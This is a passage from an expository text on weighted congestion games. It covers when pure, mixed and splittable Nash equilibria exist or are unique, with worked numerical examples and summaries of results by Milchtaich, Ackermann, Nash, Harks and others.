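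This proof requires equal weights because it relies on the departing player removing exactly the load that the newcomer added. If a player of weight 2 leaves a resource because a player of weight 1 arrived, its load falls below the old level, and players on other resources may want to switch to that resource.

Milchtaich uses players of weight 1, 2 and 3 to show that such a game may have no pure equilibrium. The original example uses payoffs, but replacing them with their reciprocals as costs leaves each player's preferences unchanged. All three players can use a common resource whose cost equals its load. The players of weight 1 and 2 can also use a second resource, and the player of weight 3 can also use a third, which is unavailable to the others.

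| Player | Cost away from the common resource | Prefers the common resource exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| weight 1 | 3.16 alone, 3.67 with the player of weight 2 | the player of weight 3 is not there |
| weight 2 | 2.86 alone, 5.45 with the player of weight 1 | the player of weight 1 is not there |
| weight 3 | 4.5 | the player of weight 2 is not there |

As in the previous section's three-player network, each player wants to make the opposite choice from the next player in a circle, so no pure equilibrium exists. The example has the fewest players and resources possible, because Milchtaich's results guarantee a pure equilibrium whenever there are only two players or only two resources, even if players differ in both weights and cost functions.

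Equilibrium can fail to exist even when players' costs differ only slightly. In *Weighted Congestion Games With Separable Preferences*, Milchtaich (2009) considers players who agree on how much congestion costs but have different fixed costs for using each resource, such as the distance to a shop. These games have an exact potential when weights are equal. With unequal weights, one game with eight players and five resources has no pure equilibrium, even though its congestion cost always rises at a decreasing rate. Mavronicolas and coauthors had already shown in *Congestion games with player-specific constants* (2007) that three players always have an equilibrium, even though their best responses may cycle. A later counterexample showed that four players may not have one.

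If the congestion cost is linear, an equilibrium exists for any number of players. The potential for affine costs still works if we add to it each player's weight times its fixed cost on the resource it uses.

### From single resources to matroids

Ackermann and colleagues asked how far players can combine resources before an equilibrium may fail to exist. Their answer uses matroids. A player's strategies are the bases of a matroid if, for any two strategies S and S′, the player can replace any resource that is only in S with some resource that is only in S′ and get another strategy.

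Single resources satisfy this rule. All sets of a fixed size also satisfy it, as when a firm needs any three of ten servers, and so do all sets of links that connect every point of a network without forming a loop. If a player's strategies satisfy the rule, they all contain the same number of resources. Routes usually violate it. For example, if one route uses roads a and b and the other uses c and d, replacing a with c or d does not give a route.

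With matroid strategies, a player who can gain by changing strategy can also gain by replacing just one resource. Takazawa (2024) proves this by contradiction in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games with Complementarities and Beyond*. Let S′ be the improving strategy that differs least from the current strategy S, and suppose that they differ in at least two resources. By a stronger form of the exchange rule, there are a resource e in S and a resource f in S′ such that replacing e with f in S and replacing f with e in S′ both give valid strategies. The first replacement changes only one resource of S, so it does not help the player, and f costs at least as much as e. The second gives a strategy closer to S than S′ is, so that strategy costs at least as much as S and therefore more than S′. This means e costs more than f, which is a contradiction.

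A single replacement works like a move in a singleton game. The list now has one entry for each resource in each player's strategy, giving that resource's cost. Suppose a player replaces e, which has cost p, with f, which has a lower cost q after the move. The cost of e is then at most p for its remaining users, and the cost of f is q for all its users, so the list falls as before. Ackermann and colleagues use a slightly different list, which has one entry per resource and uses the resource's load to break ties. Either list can be used to prove that every weighted game with matroid strategies and nondecreasing costs has a pure equilibrium.

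For example, suppose players of weight 1 and 2 each need two of three servers, and each server costs x² at load x. If both players use the same two servers, the list is (9, 9, 9, 9). The light player then switches from one of these servers to the unused one. The list falls to (9, 9, 4, 1), and the players are in equilibrium.

Ackermann and colleagues also proved that no weaker condition on each player's own set of strategies guarantees an equilibrium. For any set of strategies that does not come from a matroid once strategies containing another are removed, they construct a weighted game with nondecreasing costs and no pure equilibrium, in which two players each have a copy of the set. Any such set contains three resources such that, with suitable costs on the remaining resources, the player must choose between the first alone and the other two together. They then make the two players' resources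 overlap as in the earlier game with A, B and C.

The matroid condition is the weakest possible only for guarantees that must hold however the players' strategies overlap. The Wheatstone network in the previous section guarantees a pure equilibrium although its routes do not form a matroid, because all players travel between the same two points. The matroid condition is also the weakest possible for such guarantees when players have equal weights and player-specific costs, a case in which Ackermann and colleagues extended Milchtaich's existence proof from single resources to matroids.

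Takazawa extends the result for weighted players to games where a resource's cost may depend on exactly which players use it, as long as additional users never lower it. A player's cost also need not be the sum of its resource costs. For example, it may be the highest of them, provided that all players' strategies contain the same number of resources. *A Unified Model of Congestion Games with Priorities* (2024) also extends the result, proving that equilibria exist in several kinds of matroid game where resources give some players priority over others.

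Matroid strategies do not guarantee a pure equilibrium for every way of combining costs. In *Congestion Games with Mixed Objectives* (2016), a player's cost is a weighted average of a sum and a maximum, which may use different cost functions for the same resource. Singleton versions of these games always have a pure equilibrium, but some matroid versions do not, even with equal player weights and linear costs. Takazawa notes that matroid versions always have one if the cost used for the maximum is a nondecreasing function of the cost used for the sum, with the same function for every resource.

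A polymatroid is the counterpart of a matroid for players who can divide their weight. It limits the total amount that a player can place on each group of resources. *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (Harks, 2026) proves that such a game has exactly one equilibrium if the cost functions are strictly increasing, convex and continuously differentiable. This holds even if the players have different total weights and different cost functions, a combination that can rule out a pure equilibrium when each player must choose a single resource.

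## Mixed equilibria in weighted games

The weighted games in the last two sections that have no pure equilibrium all have a mixed one. Each has finitely many players and strategies, and Nash's existence theorem covers every such game, whatever its weights and cost functions and whether or not it has a potential. However, game theorists disagree about what the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium describe, since few people seem to choose their routes at random.

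### Existence without a potential

A mixed strategy for a player with k strategies is a list of k probabilities that add up to 1. With two strategies, the possible lists form a line segment, and with three they form a triangle. The mixed profiles, which contain one list for each player, form a set that is compact (closed and bounded) and convex (it contains the line segment between any two of its points). The pure profiles are only the corners of this set.

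Once the other players' probabilities are fixed, each of a player's strategies has a definite expected cost. The expected cost of a mixed strategy is the average of these costs, weighted by the player's own probabilities, so it is linear in those probabilities and can't be lower than that of the best single strategy. A mixed strategy is therefore a best reply exactly when every strategy played with positive probability has the lowest expected cost.

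Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proves existence by means of a rule for adjusting the probabilities. For each strategy s, let g_s be the amount that the player would save by switching to s for certain, or zero if the switch would save nothing. The rule replaces the player's probability p_s with

(p_s + g_s) / (1 + the sum of all the player's g's).

Suppose players 1 and 2 both choose strategy A in the cubic game. Player 2 could lower its unit cost from 81 to 80 by switching to B, so the rule changes its probability of choosing A from 1 to 1/(1 + 1) = ½. Player 1 cannot gain by switching, so its probabilities stay the same.

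The new probabilities vary continuously with the old ones. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map from a compact convex set to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. An unchanged point must be an equilibrium. Each player uses at least one strategy that costs no less than the player's average. That strategy's g is zero, so the rule divides its probability by one plus the sum of the player's g's. The probability stays the same only if that sum is zero, which means that no switch would lower the player's cost.

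An earlier proof, in Nash's *Equilibrium points in n person games* (1950), takes about a page and works with best replies directly. A mixture of two best replies is also a best reply, so a player's best replies form a convex set. The proof then uses Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to maps that assign a convex set to each point, if the sets vary in a suitably continuous way. The argument fails for pure strategies because a player's best reply can jump from one strategy to another with nothing in between.

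Nash's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium in a finite weighted game even if cost functions are discontinuous, whereas a Wardrop equilibrium may then fail to exist. Finitely many players can produce only finitely many loads on a resource, so expected costs are polynomials in the players' mixing probabilities, however the cost function behaves between those loads. Unlike a potential argument, Nash's proof does not identify a quantity that falls with every improving move, so it gives no reason to expect that players who keep making such moves will reach an equilibrium.

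### The load that a player expects to meet

In a mixed equilibrium, players choose independently of one another. If player i uses resource e, its expected cost per unit of weight there is

E[c_e(w_i + weight of the other players on e)].

The equilibrium condition is that every strategy a player uses with positive probability has the lowest sum of these amounts over its resources. Cominetti and colleagues call the quantity inside the cost function the conditional load. It includes the player's full weight, even if the player rarely uses the resource, because the player incurs the resource's cost only when using it.

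If x_e is the expected load on e and player i, of weight w_i, uses e with probability p, then the expected load on e given that i uses it is x_e + w_i(1 − p). This is why the players of weight 3 and 1 in the first section's coin-tossing example expected loads of 3.5 and 2.5, although the expected load on each resource was 2.

If costs are affine, a player needs only these averages, because the expected value of a_e x + b_e is a_e times the expected load plus b_e. With a curved cost function, the spread of the load matters too. Suppose a player of weight 1 considers a road with cost x² that a player of weight 2 uses half the time. If the first player takes this road, the load is 1 or 3 with equal probability. The expected load is 2, and the cost at that load is 4, but the expected cost is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. A player who considered only the average load would therefore choose this road over one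 that costs 4.5 at any load, even though the other road has the lower expected cost.

For the cost function x², the difference between the two calculations is the variance of the other players' weight on the road. A player of weight w who uses the road with probability p contributes w²p(1 − p) to this variance, which in the example is 4 × ¼ = 1. Doubling a player's weight therefore quadruples its contribution. A variable load also has a higher expected cost than a steady load with the same average under other cost functions that grow steeper, and a lower expected cost under functions that flatten out. With √x, the expected cost in the example is about 1.37, compared with 1.41 at the average load.

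### Solving the cubic game

In Harks and Klimm's cubic game, players 1 and 2 have weights 1 and 2 and each choose between strategies A and B, while player 3 has no choice. Player 1's unit cost is 62 if the two letters match and 66 if they differ. Player 2's unit cost is 81 if they match and 80 if they differ.

Let p be the probability that player 1 chooses A, and q the probability that player 2 does. Player 1's expected unit costs are

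- for A: 62q + 66(1 − q) = 66 − 4q;
- for B: 66q + 62(1 − q) = 62 + 4q.

These are equal only if q = ½, and both are then 64. Player 2's expected unit costs are

- for A: 81p + 80(1 − p) = 80 + p;
- for B: 80p + 81(1 − p) = 81 − p.

These are equal only if p = ½, and both are then 80.5. Tossing fair coins is therefore an equilibrium.

No other probabilities work. If q were above ½, player 1 would choose A for certain. Player 2 would then choose B, which would make q zero. If q were below ½, player 1 would choose B for certain and player 2 would choose A, which would make q one. So q must be ½. Player 2 then uses both strategies, which it does only if it is indifferent between them, so p must also be ½.

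Symmetry leads to the same answer. Nash also proved that every finite game has an equilibrium that is unchanged by all the game's symmetries. In the cubic game, swapping A and B for both players at once doesn't change any costs, so there must be an equilibrium in which each player chooses A and B with equal probability.

Neither player can lower their expected cost by changing strategy, but once both routes have been drawn at random, one player would always gain by switching. If the letters match, player 2 would save 1 per unit of weight by switching, and if they differ, player 1 would save 4. The mixed equilibrium does not remove the improvement cycle described earlier.

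### Many equilibria in one game

The cubic game has only one mixed equilibrium, but other games have many. Cominetti and colleagues consider players of equal weight choosing between two parallel roads with the same strictly increasing cost function. Some players may choose a road for certain while the rest randomise so that both roads have the same expected cost. For example, if there are four players of weight 1 and each road's cost equals its load, the game has 27 equilibria:

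| Certain to take road 1 | Certain to take road 2 | Players who randomise | Their probability of road 1 | Number of equilibria | Cost to players with a certain choice | Cost to players who randomise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | – | 6 | 2 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | ½ | 12 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | ¼ | 4 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | ¾ | 4 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | ½ | 1 | – | 2.5 |

In the third row, the expected loads are 1.75 and 2.25, so even the expected loads can differ between equilibria, whereas a continuum with a total load of 4 always splits evenly.

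The last row is a fully mixed equilibrium, in which every player uses every strategy with positive probability. Mavronicolas and Spirakis introduced this idea for Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's model of parallel links, where the delay on link j is its load divided by its capacity c_j. Let n be the number of players, m the number of links, W the total weight and C the total capacity. As Gairing and colleagues report, player i's probability of choosing link j in a fully mixed equilibrium must be

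(1 − m c_j/C) × (1 − W/((n − 1)w_i)) + c_j/C.

If this number is strictly between 0 and 1 for every player and link, the game has exactly one fully mixed equilibrium; otherwise it has none. On identical links, c_j/C is 1/m, so the first term is zero and every player chooses each link with probability 1/m, whatever the player's weight.

Suppose two links have capacities 3 and 2, and two players have weights 5 and 4. In the fully mixed equilibrium, the heavier player takes the faster link with probability 0.76 and the lighter player takes it with probability 0.85. The lighter player's probability makes the heavier player indifferent between the links, because the heavier player's expected delay is (5 + 3.4)/3 = 2.8 on the faster link and (5 + 0.6)/2 = 2.8 on the slower one. If the weights are 2 and 1 instead, the heavier player is indifferent only when the lighter player takes the faster link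 with probability 1, so no fully mixed equilibrium exists.

Gairing and colleagues also report that no player has a higher expected delay in any other equilibrium than in the fully mixed one. We can prove this by adding up capacities. Let d_i be player i's expected delay in some equilibrium. Each link would give the player a delay of at least d_i, so the player's weight plus the others' expected weight on link j is at least d_i c_j. Summing over all m links gives

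m w_i + (W − w_i) ≥ d_i C,

so d_i is at most [W + (m − 1)w_i]/C. In a fully mixed equilibrium, the player's delay is the same on every link, so d_i equals this limit. For the players of weight 5 and 4, the limits are 2.8 and 2.6.

### Population shares instead of coin tosses

In a continuum, different members of a population can make different choices, so nobody needs to randomise. *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games* (Schmeidler, 1973) extends Nash's theorem to a continuum of players and proves that a pure equilibrium exists if, roughly, each player's payoff depends on the other players only through the share of them choosing each strategy. For example, suppose every driver tosses a fair coin to choose between two roads. If half the drivers take each road for certain instead, the loads stay the same, so each driver is still indifferent between the roads.

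We can replace the three players in the cubic game with populations whose total loads are 1, 2 and 1. In equilibrium, the first two populations each split evenly between A and B. The load is 1.5 on resources 1, 2, 5 and 6, and 2.5 on resources 3 and 4, so the cost of either strategy is 2 × 1.5³ + 2.5³, or about 22.4. These are the only equilibrium loads because x³ is strictly increasing.

The expected loads in the atomic game's mixed equilibrium are also 1.5 and 2.5, but its expected costs are much higher for two reasons. An atomic player adds its whole weight to every resource it uses, and the other player places either all of its weight on a resource or none. The table shows these effects separately.

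| Cost per unit of weight | Player 1 (weight 1) | Player 2 (weight 2) |
|---|---|---|
| at the expected loads, as in the continuum | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| at the expected conditional loads | 43 | 74.1 |
| expected cost in the mixed equilibrium | 64 | 80.5 |

The second effect is larger for player 1, who faces the random choices of a player twice its weight.

If the players in a continuum randomised independently, the chance variations would cancel out and the loads would be certain, so nobody would want to change their choice after seeing the result. This absence of regret is called the ex post Nash property, and the cubic game lacks it. *Strategic uncertainty and the ex post Nash property in large games* (Khan, Rath and colleagues, 2015) studies the role of independent randomisation in games with a continuum of players.

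The two models can give different expected loads. Wu, Möhring and colleagues (2021), in *A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games*, give an example with two players of weight 2 and two roads. The first road costs x² at load x, and the second always costs 2. A player on the first road would have a unit cost of at least 4, so in the only equilibrium, pure or mixed, both players take the second road and the loads are (0, 4). In a continuum with the same total load, traffic uses the first road until its cost reaches 2, so the loads are √2 and 4 − √2, or about 1.41 and 2.59.

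Wu and colleagues also define a mixed Wardrop equilibrium, in which players compare the roads' expected costs without assuming that their own weight is on the road they are considering. In the example, suppose each player takes the first road with a probability of about 0.21. Its load is usually 0, sometimes 2 and occasionally 4, and its expected cost, the expected value of x², is 2, which equals the cost of the second road. The expected load on the first road is about 0.83, which differs from both 0 and 1.41. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because the average cost of 2 includes the times when the first road is empty, whereas a player who uses it always faces a cost of at least 4.

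### What the probabilities describe

One objection to mixed equilibria is that people rarely seem to randomise on purpose. A haulier choosing a road for a convoy would normally pick one and be able to give a reason. Another is that even players who did randomise would have no reason to use the equilibrium probabilities. In the cubic game's equilibrium, both strategies have the same expected cost for player 1, so player 1 could choose A nine times out of ten without doing worse. It has to choose each strategy with equal probability only to keep player 2 indifferent, which player 1 doesn't care about.

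One reply is that the probabilities describe beliefs. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) write in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* that the concept can model either a steady state in which players choose according to probabilistic rules or players who are uncertain about what their opponents will do. Under the second reading, q = ½ means that player 1 thinks player 2 is equally likely to choose either letter, even if player 2 has already made a definite choice. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, similarly takes an equilibrium strategy to describe both a plan of action and the considerations that make the plan optimal.

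This answers the first objection but makes the equilibrium less useful for prediction. The equilibrium describes what players 1 and 2 expect of each other, and any of the four profiles could still occur. With three or more players, it also requires everyone to hold the same beliefs about any given opponent and to treat the opponents' choices as independent.

Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, offered another reply, now called purification. A game's stated costs are only approximate, and each player may have small private reasons to prefer one strategy. Suppose players 1 and 2 each have an extra unit cost for using A, known only to that player and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.1. Player 1 chooses A if its extra cost is less than 8q − 4, the amount by which A is otherwise cheaper. Player 2 chooses A if its extra cost is less than 1 − 2p. The two rules are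 consistent if p is about 0.475 and q about 0.506. If the largest possible extra cost is 0.01 instead, p is about 0.4975 and q about 0.5006.

As the extra costs shrink, the probabilities approach those of the mixed equilibrium, but no player randomizes. Each player has a strict preference unless its extra cost falls exactly on the threshold, which is unlikely. This answers both objections, because the probabilities come from the variation in private costs and players do not have to choose them. However, each player must know roughly how the other's private costs vary.

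*Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* (1983) shows that, under fairly weak conditions on players' private information, a player can replace any mixed strategy with a pure one without appreciably changing anyone's expected payoff. For instance, a driver could take A when the minutes on the clock at departure are even and B when they are odd. If the other player cannot observe or predict the departure time, this rule works as well as flipping a coin.

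Players may also randomise deliberately, to hide their intentions. If player 2 in the cubic game finds out that player 1 will choose A, it will choose B, and player 1's cost will be 66. If player 2 finds out only that player 1 will toss a coin, it learns nothing useful. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* combines this older idea with Harsanyi's. In its model of two-player games, players differ in how likely they think it is that the opponent will discover their mixed strategy. The paper shows that, in almost all such games, these players can approximate any sufficiently well-behaved mixed equilibrium while almost every one of them strictly prefers what it does.

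Another reply is based on repeated play. Suppose players 1 and 2 play the cubic game every day, and each chooses the best reply to how often the other has used A and B so far, a learning rule called fictitious play. Their choices keep following the improvement cycle, but each player's overall frequency of A approaches ½. The probabilities then describe long-run behaviour, even though neither player randomises. However, the players repeat their choices in longer and longer runs, so an opponent who noticed the pattern could predict them on most days.

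Many other learning rules guarantee only that, in the long run, no player could have done appreciably better on average by using the same strategy every day. The result is a coarse correlated equilibrium, which need not be a mixed equilibrium because the players' choices may depend on each other. In the game with players of weight 3 and 1 and two resources whose costs equal their loads, suppose the players use different resources and swap every day. Each uses each resource half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, but they never share one, so their unit costs are 3 and 1. If one player had stayed on one resource while the other kept swapping, its average unit cost would have been 3.5 for the heavier player or 2.5 for the lighter one. These are also their expected unit costs in the mixed equilibrium.

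In the cubic game, the two concepts agree. Player 1 could match at least half the time by always choosing the letter player 2 uses more often, so player 1 has no regret only if the letters already match at least half the time. By the same argument, player 2 has no regret only if the letters differ at least half the time. Both conditions hold only if the letters match exactly half the time and each player uses A and B equally often. Each of the four profiles then occurs a quarter of the time, as it would with independent coin tosses.

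## Large players who may split their weight

In the cubic game's mixed equilibrium, players 1 and 2 each choose between their two strategies with equal probability, but always put their whole weight on the one they choose. A haulier with many lorries could instead send half of them each way at the same time. Such a player is still large enough to change the loads, so studying its behaviour separates the effects of size alone from those of having to keep the weight together.

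### The marginal cost condition

In an atomic splittable game, player i can divide its weight among its strategies in any proportions. Let x_ie be the amount it puts on resource e. The load L_e is the sum of these amounts over all players, and player i's total cost is

Σ_e x_ie c_e(L_e).

In equilibrium, no player can lower its total cost by dividing its weight differently.

Suppose player i adds a small amount ε to resource e. The new weight costs about ε c_e(L_e). It also raises the cost per unit by about ε c_e′(L_e), where c_e′ is the slope of the cost function, and the player pays this increase on the x_ie units it already has there. Per unit of added weight, the player's total cost therefore rises by its marginal cost,

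c_e(L_e) + x_ie c_e′(L_e).

A strategy's marginal cost is the sum of these amounts over its resources. If a strategy the player uses had a higher marginal cost than another, the player would gain by moving a little weight from the first to the second. So in equilibrium, all the strategies a player uses have the same marginal cost, and no unused strategy has a lower one.

Wardrop's condition has no second term, because a non-atomic player has no other weight on the road to slow down. At the opposite extreme, where one player controls all the traffic, x_ie equals L_e and the player minimises total cost, as Wardrop's second criterion requires.

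Wan (2015), in *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games*, uses an example with two roads whose costs per unit are 10 + x and 1 + 10x at load x. With a total load of 1, the equilibrium depends on who controls the traffic:

| Control of the traffic | Load on first road | Load on second road | Unit cost on first road | Unit cost on second road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one player | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10.50 | 6.00 |
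| two players of weight ½ | 0.36 | 0.64 | 10.36 | 7.36 |
| a continuum | 0.09 | 0.91 | 10.09 | 10.09 |

With two players, each unit of weight faces a delay 3 higher on the first road than on the second. The gap persists because each player already has 0.32 on the second road, and moving more weight there would slow that weight down. Indivisibility plays no part, since either player could move as little weight as it liked.

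Larger players also make more use of the higher-cost road. Suppose one of the two players hands its weight to two deputies, who control ¼ each and act independently. Each deputy sends only 9% of its weight by the first road, while the remaining player of weight ½ now sends 50%, up from 36%. The deputies' joint cost is about 4.13, compared with about 4.23 for the player before the split, because their rival leaves them more room on the lower-cost road. The rival's cost rises from 4.23 to 4.59. Wan proves that on two parallel roads with convex, strictly increasing and continuously differentiable costs, a player who splits in this way never lowers its rivals' costs.

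### The cubic game when players can split

In the cubic game, players 1 and 2 have weights 1 and 2, and each chooses between strategies A and B. Player 3 has no choice. Every resource costs x³ per unit at load x.

Suppose players 1 and 2 each split their weight evenly between A and B. The loads and unit costs are then the same as in the continuum version of the game, with a load of 1.5 on four of the resources and 2.5 on the two that player 3 uses. For players 1 and 2, either strategy has a cost of 2 × 3.375 + 15.625 = 22.375. Player 3's cost is 2 × 15.625 = 31.25.

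The slope of x³ is 3x², which is 6.75 at load 1.5 and 18.75 at load 2.5. The marginal cost of either strategy is

- for player 1: 2 × (3.375 + ½ × 6.75) + (15.625 + ½ × 18.75) = 38.5;
- for player 2: 2 × (3.375 + 6.75) + (15.625 + 18.75) = 54.625.

Neither player gains by shifting weight, so the even split is an equilibrium. The players' size makes no difference here because strategies A and B are symmetric, which makes the extra term in the marginal cost the same for both.

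Splitting therefore lets players 1 and 2 avoid the much higher expected costs of the mixed equilibrium, 64 and 80.5. Those costs come from placing their full weight at once and from random overlap. Player 3 places its full weight in every version of the game, so only the random overlap affects it. In Harks and Klimm's figures, its unit cost is 35 when the other two players choose the same letter and 65 when they choose different letters. If those two choose by flipping fair coins, the average is 50, compared with 31.25 when they split evenly.

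### Which costs guarantee an equilibrium

The even split in the cubic game follows from symmetry, but a splittable game usually needs a general proof that an equilibrium exists. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem proves this if each player's total cost is continuous and is convex in how that player divides its weight. Each player's best divisions then form a convex set, as the best mixed strategies do in Nash's proof. In Nash's setting, expected cost is linear in a player's own probabilities whatever the cost functions are, but in a splittable game, total cost may not be convex in the amounts a player sends.

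Harks (2026), in *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, assumes twice continuously differentiable costs for which c(x) never falls as load rises and x c(x) is convex. If a player has an amount r on a resource with load s, the second derivative of its cost there is

2c′(s) + r c″(s).

If the cost curve grows steeper, neither term of 2c′(s) + r c″(s) is negative. If it flattens out, the second term is negative, but the sum is still at least zero, because r is at most s and the convexity of x c(x) means that 2c′(s) + s c″(s) is at least zero. The cost function c therefore need not be convex.

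Fourth-power road delays meet these conditions, as do queueing delays when the load is below capacity. Neither kind of delay guarantees a pure equilibrium when players cannot split their weight.

The proof can break down when a facility's cost per unit of weight falls as its load rises. Suppose one player of weight 2 uses two facilities that each cost 3 minus their load per unit. Putting all the weight on either facility costs 2 × 1 = 2, while an even split costs 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 4. These two all-or-nothing divisions are the player's best, and every division between them costs more, so the set of best divisions is not convex.

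### Splitting does not restore the potential

With affine costs c_e(x) = a_e x + b_e, the potential for weighted games still works if we replace each player's weight by the amount it has on the resource:

Φ = Σ_e [(a_e/2)(L_e² + Σ_i x_ie²) + b_e L_e].

The derivative of Φ with respect to x_ie is a_e L_e + b_e + a_e x_ie, which is player i's marginal cost. Φ is convex when the slopes a_e are not negative, so minimising it gives an equilibrium.

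According to Harks, quadratic costs are already enough to rule out a potential in general. An exact potential requires player j's weight to affect player i's marginal cost by the same amount as player i's weight affects player j's. On a shared resource, these effects are

c′(L) + x_i c″(L) and c′(L) + x_j c″(L),

and they differ by c″(L)(x_i − x_j). Unless the cost function is affine, they can be equal only when the two players have the same amount on the resource.

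Equal weights therefore no longer guarantee an exact potential, as they do in Rosenthal's game. Suppose two players of weight 1 can each divide their weight between a shared road with cost x² and a free private road. If player 1 sends 1 on the shared road and player 2 sends ½, player 1's marginal cost rises at a rate of 5 as player 2 sends more, while player 2's rises at a rate of 4 as player 1 sends more. An exact potential requires these rates to be equal. Exponential costs do not help either, because the ratio between the rates changes with the amounts that the players send.

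### When there is only one equilibrium

Without a convex potential, proving uniqueness requires a direct comparison of two equilibria, x and y. At x, no player can gain by shifting its weight towards its division in y, and at y no player can gain by shifting towards x. Adding these conditions over all players and resources shows that

Σ_i Σ_e [marginal cost at x − marginal cost at y] × (x_ie − y_ie) ≤ 0.

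If the cost functions make this sum positive whenever two profiles differ, a property called strict monotonicity, the game can have only one equilibrium. Harks shows that they do so in every game with n players exactly when, in addition to the conditions for existence,

- x c″(x) ≤ [2(n + 1)/(n − 1)] c′(x) at every load;
- c(x) + x c′(x) is strictly increasing.

These conditions guarantee a unique equilibrium for any compact convex sets of strategies. Harks also proves a converse for classes of cost functions that are closed under multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. If any function in such a class fails either condition, some n-player game with costs from the class has more than one equilibrium. This holds even on loop-free networks of one-way roads where all costs are positive.

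For a cost of x^d, the first condition becomes d − 1 ≤ 2(n + 1)/(n − 1), so the highest whole power that guarantees uniqueness depends on the number of players:

| Number of players | Highest power |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 or 5 | 4 |
| 6 or more | 3 |

The even split is therefore the only splittable equilibrium of the cubic game. Fourth-power road delays guarantee uniqueness for up to five players, but not for six.

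The limit comes from cases where one player has the whole load s on a resource. Suppose this player withdraws a small amount ε while the others together add 2ε, so that the load rises by ε. The cost per unit rises by about ε c′(s). The player's smaller weight lowers its marginal cost by the same amount, but the steeper slope raises it by about ε s c″(s). The player's marginal cost therefore rises overall, which gives it a stronger reason to withdraw more. If the cost curve steepens fast enough, such changes can lead to a second equilibrium.

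A game with three resources and three players of weight 1 can have more than one equilibrium. Suppose each player can use either its own resource or the other two players' resources together, and every resource costs x⁶ + 5.1. In one equilibrium, all players use only their own resources. Each player's marginal cost is then 6.1 + 6 = 12.1 on its own resource and 2 × 6.1 = 12.2 on the other pair, so no player gains by moving weight. In another equilibrium, each player puts about 0.92 on its own resource and 0.08 on the other pair, and both strategies have a marginal cost of about 14.9. Each player's total cost is 6.1 in the first equilibrium and about 7.3 in the second. If every resource cost x⁵ plus a constant instead, Harks's theorem would rule out multiple equilibria.

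Like a potential, monotonicity also helps explain how players reach equilibrium. Harks considers a process where all players continuously shift their weight towards the division that would have the lowest cost at the current marginal costs. If every cost function meets the first condition, the process approaches the set of equilibria from any starting point.

Restricting the strategies can remove the need for any limit on how quickly the cost curve steepens. An example is Harks's uniqueness theorem for polymatroid games, mentioned earlier, which allows any smooth, strictly increasing and convex costs. The proof is simplest for parallel roads. Suppose two equilibria x and y have different loads. Since the total load is the same, some player has less weight in x than in y on the roads that carry less traffic in x. We can then find two roads, e and f, such that

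- e has a lower load in x than in y, and the player has less weight there;
- f has at least as high a load in x as in y, and the player has more weight there.

The player's marginal cost on e is therefore lower in x than in y, and its marginal cost on f is higher. The player uses f in x, so its marginal cost on f is at most that on e in x. It uses e in y, so its marginal cost on e is at most that on f in y. These four comparisons contradict one another. If the loads are the same in both equilibria but the players' shares differ, a similar argument applies to the shares alone.

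In other polymatroid games, a player may have to shift weight among several resources at once. Harks uses a theorem about exchanges between matroid bases to find a suitable shift. This result does not cover the game with cost x⁶ + 5.1, because polymatroid strategies always place the same total amount, while one unit of weight in that game uses either one resource or two.

### Splitting into whole units

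A haulier can divide its fleet between routes but cannot split a single lorry. In the cubic game, this limited freedom is enough to restore a pure equilibrium. Suppose player 2 can send its two units separately, while player 1 still has one unit. If player 2 sends one unit each way and player 1 chooses A, player 1 meets loads of 2, 2 and 3, so its cost is 8 + 8 + 27 = 43. Its cost would also be 43 on B. Player 2's total cost is 24 + 29 = 53, compared with at least 160 if it kept both units together, so neither player gains by changing.

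Whole units do not always produce this result. Rosenthal describes a dispatcher with two taxis and another player with one vehicle. All three vehicles start at the same place and can take either of two roads. Each vehicle's cost is 2x + 3 on the first road at load x, and 0, 6 or 7 on the second at loads 1, 2 and 3. Taxis that take the first road then continue on another road, where each taxi's cost is four times the number of taxis there. The table gives the single vehicle's cost, then the dispatcher's total cost.

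| Single vehicle | Both taxis on first road | One taxi on each | Both taxis on second road |
|---|---|---|---|
| first road | 9, 34 | 7, 11 | 5, 12 |
| second road | 0, 30 | 6, 15 | 7, 14 |

If the single vehicle takes the first road, the dispatcher does best to send one taxi on each road. The single vehicle then prefers the second road, where its cost is 6 instead of 7. The dispatcher responds by sending both taxis on the second road, and the single vehicle returns to the first, where its cost is 5 instead of 7. The cycle then repeats, so no pure equilibrium exists.

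Whole units may not be the only obstacle to equilibrium in Rosenthal's example. On the second road, load times unit cost is 0, 12 and 21 at loads 1, 2 and 3. This is not convex, so the existence theorem for continuous splitting would not apply either. Tran-Thanh, Polukarov and colleagues avoid this complication in an example from *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria*. One player with 3 units and another with 1 share two identical roads that cost 3, 8, 10 and 12 per unit at loads 1 to 4. Load times unit cost is then 3, 16, 30 and 48, which is convex.

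The larger player always prefers to put two units on the smaller player's road and one on the other, for a total cost of 2 × 10 + 3 = 23. The smaller player's cost is then 10, which it can lower to 8 by switching roads. The larger player then rearranges its units, and the cycle repeats. If both players could divide their weight continuously, splitting it evenly between the roads would be an equilibrium, provided that load times unit cost stayed convex between the whole numbers. An even split would require the larger player to put 1½ units on each road and the smaller player ½, which is impossible with whole units.

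Tran-Thanh and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium exists if the cost per unit is increasing and convex and each player can distribute its units freely among the single resources open to it. Improving moves may still cycle, as in an example with players of 14 and 36 units and five resources, but some sequence of them leads to an equilibrium from any starting profile. With affine costs, improving moves cannot cycle for any set of strategies, because the affine potential also changes by exactly the mover's cost change when a player moves whole units.

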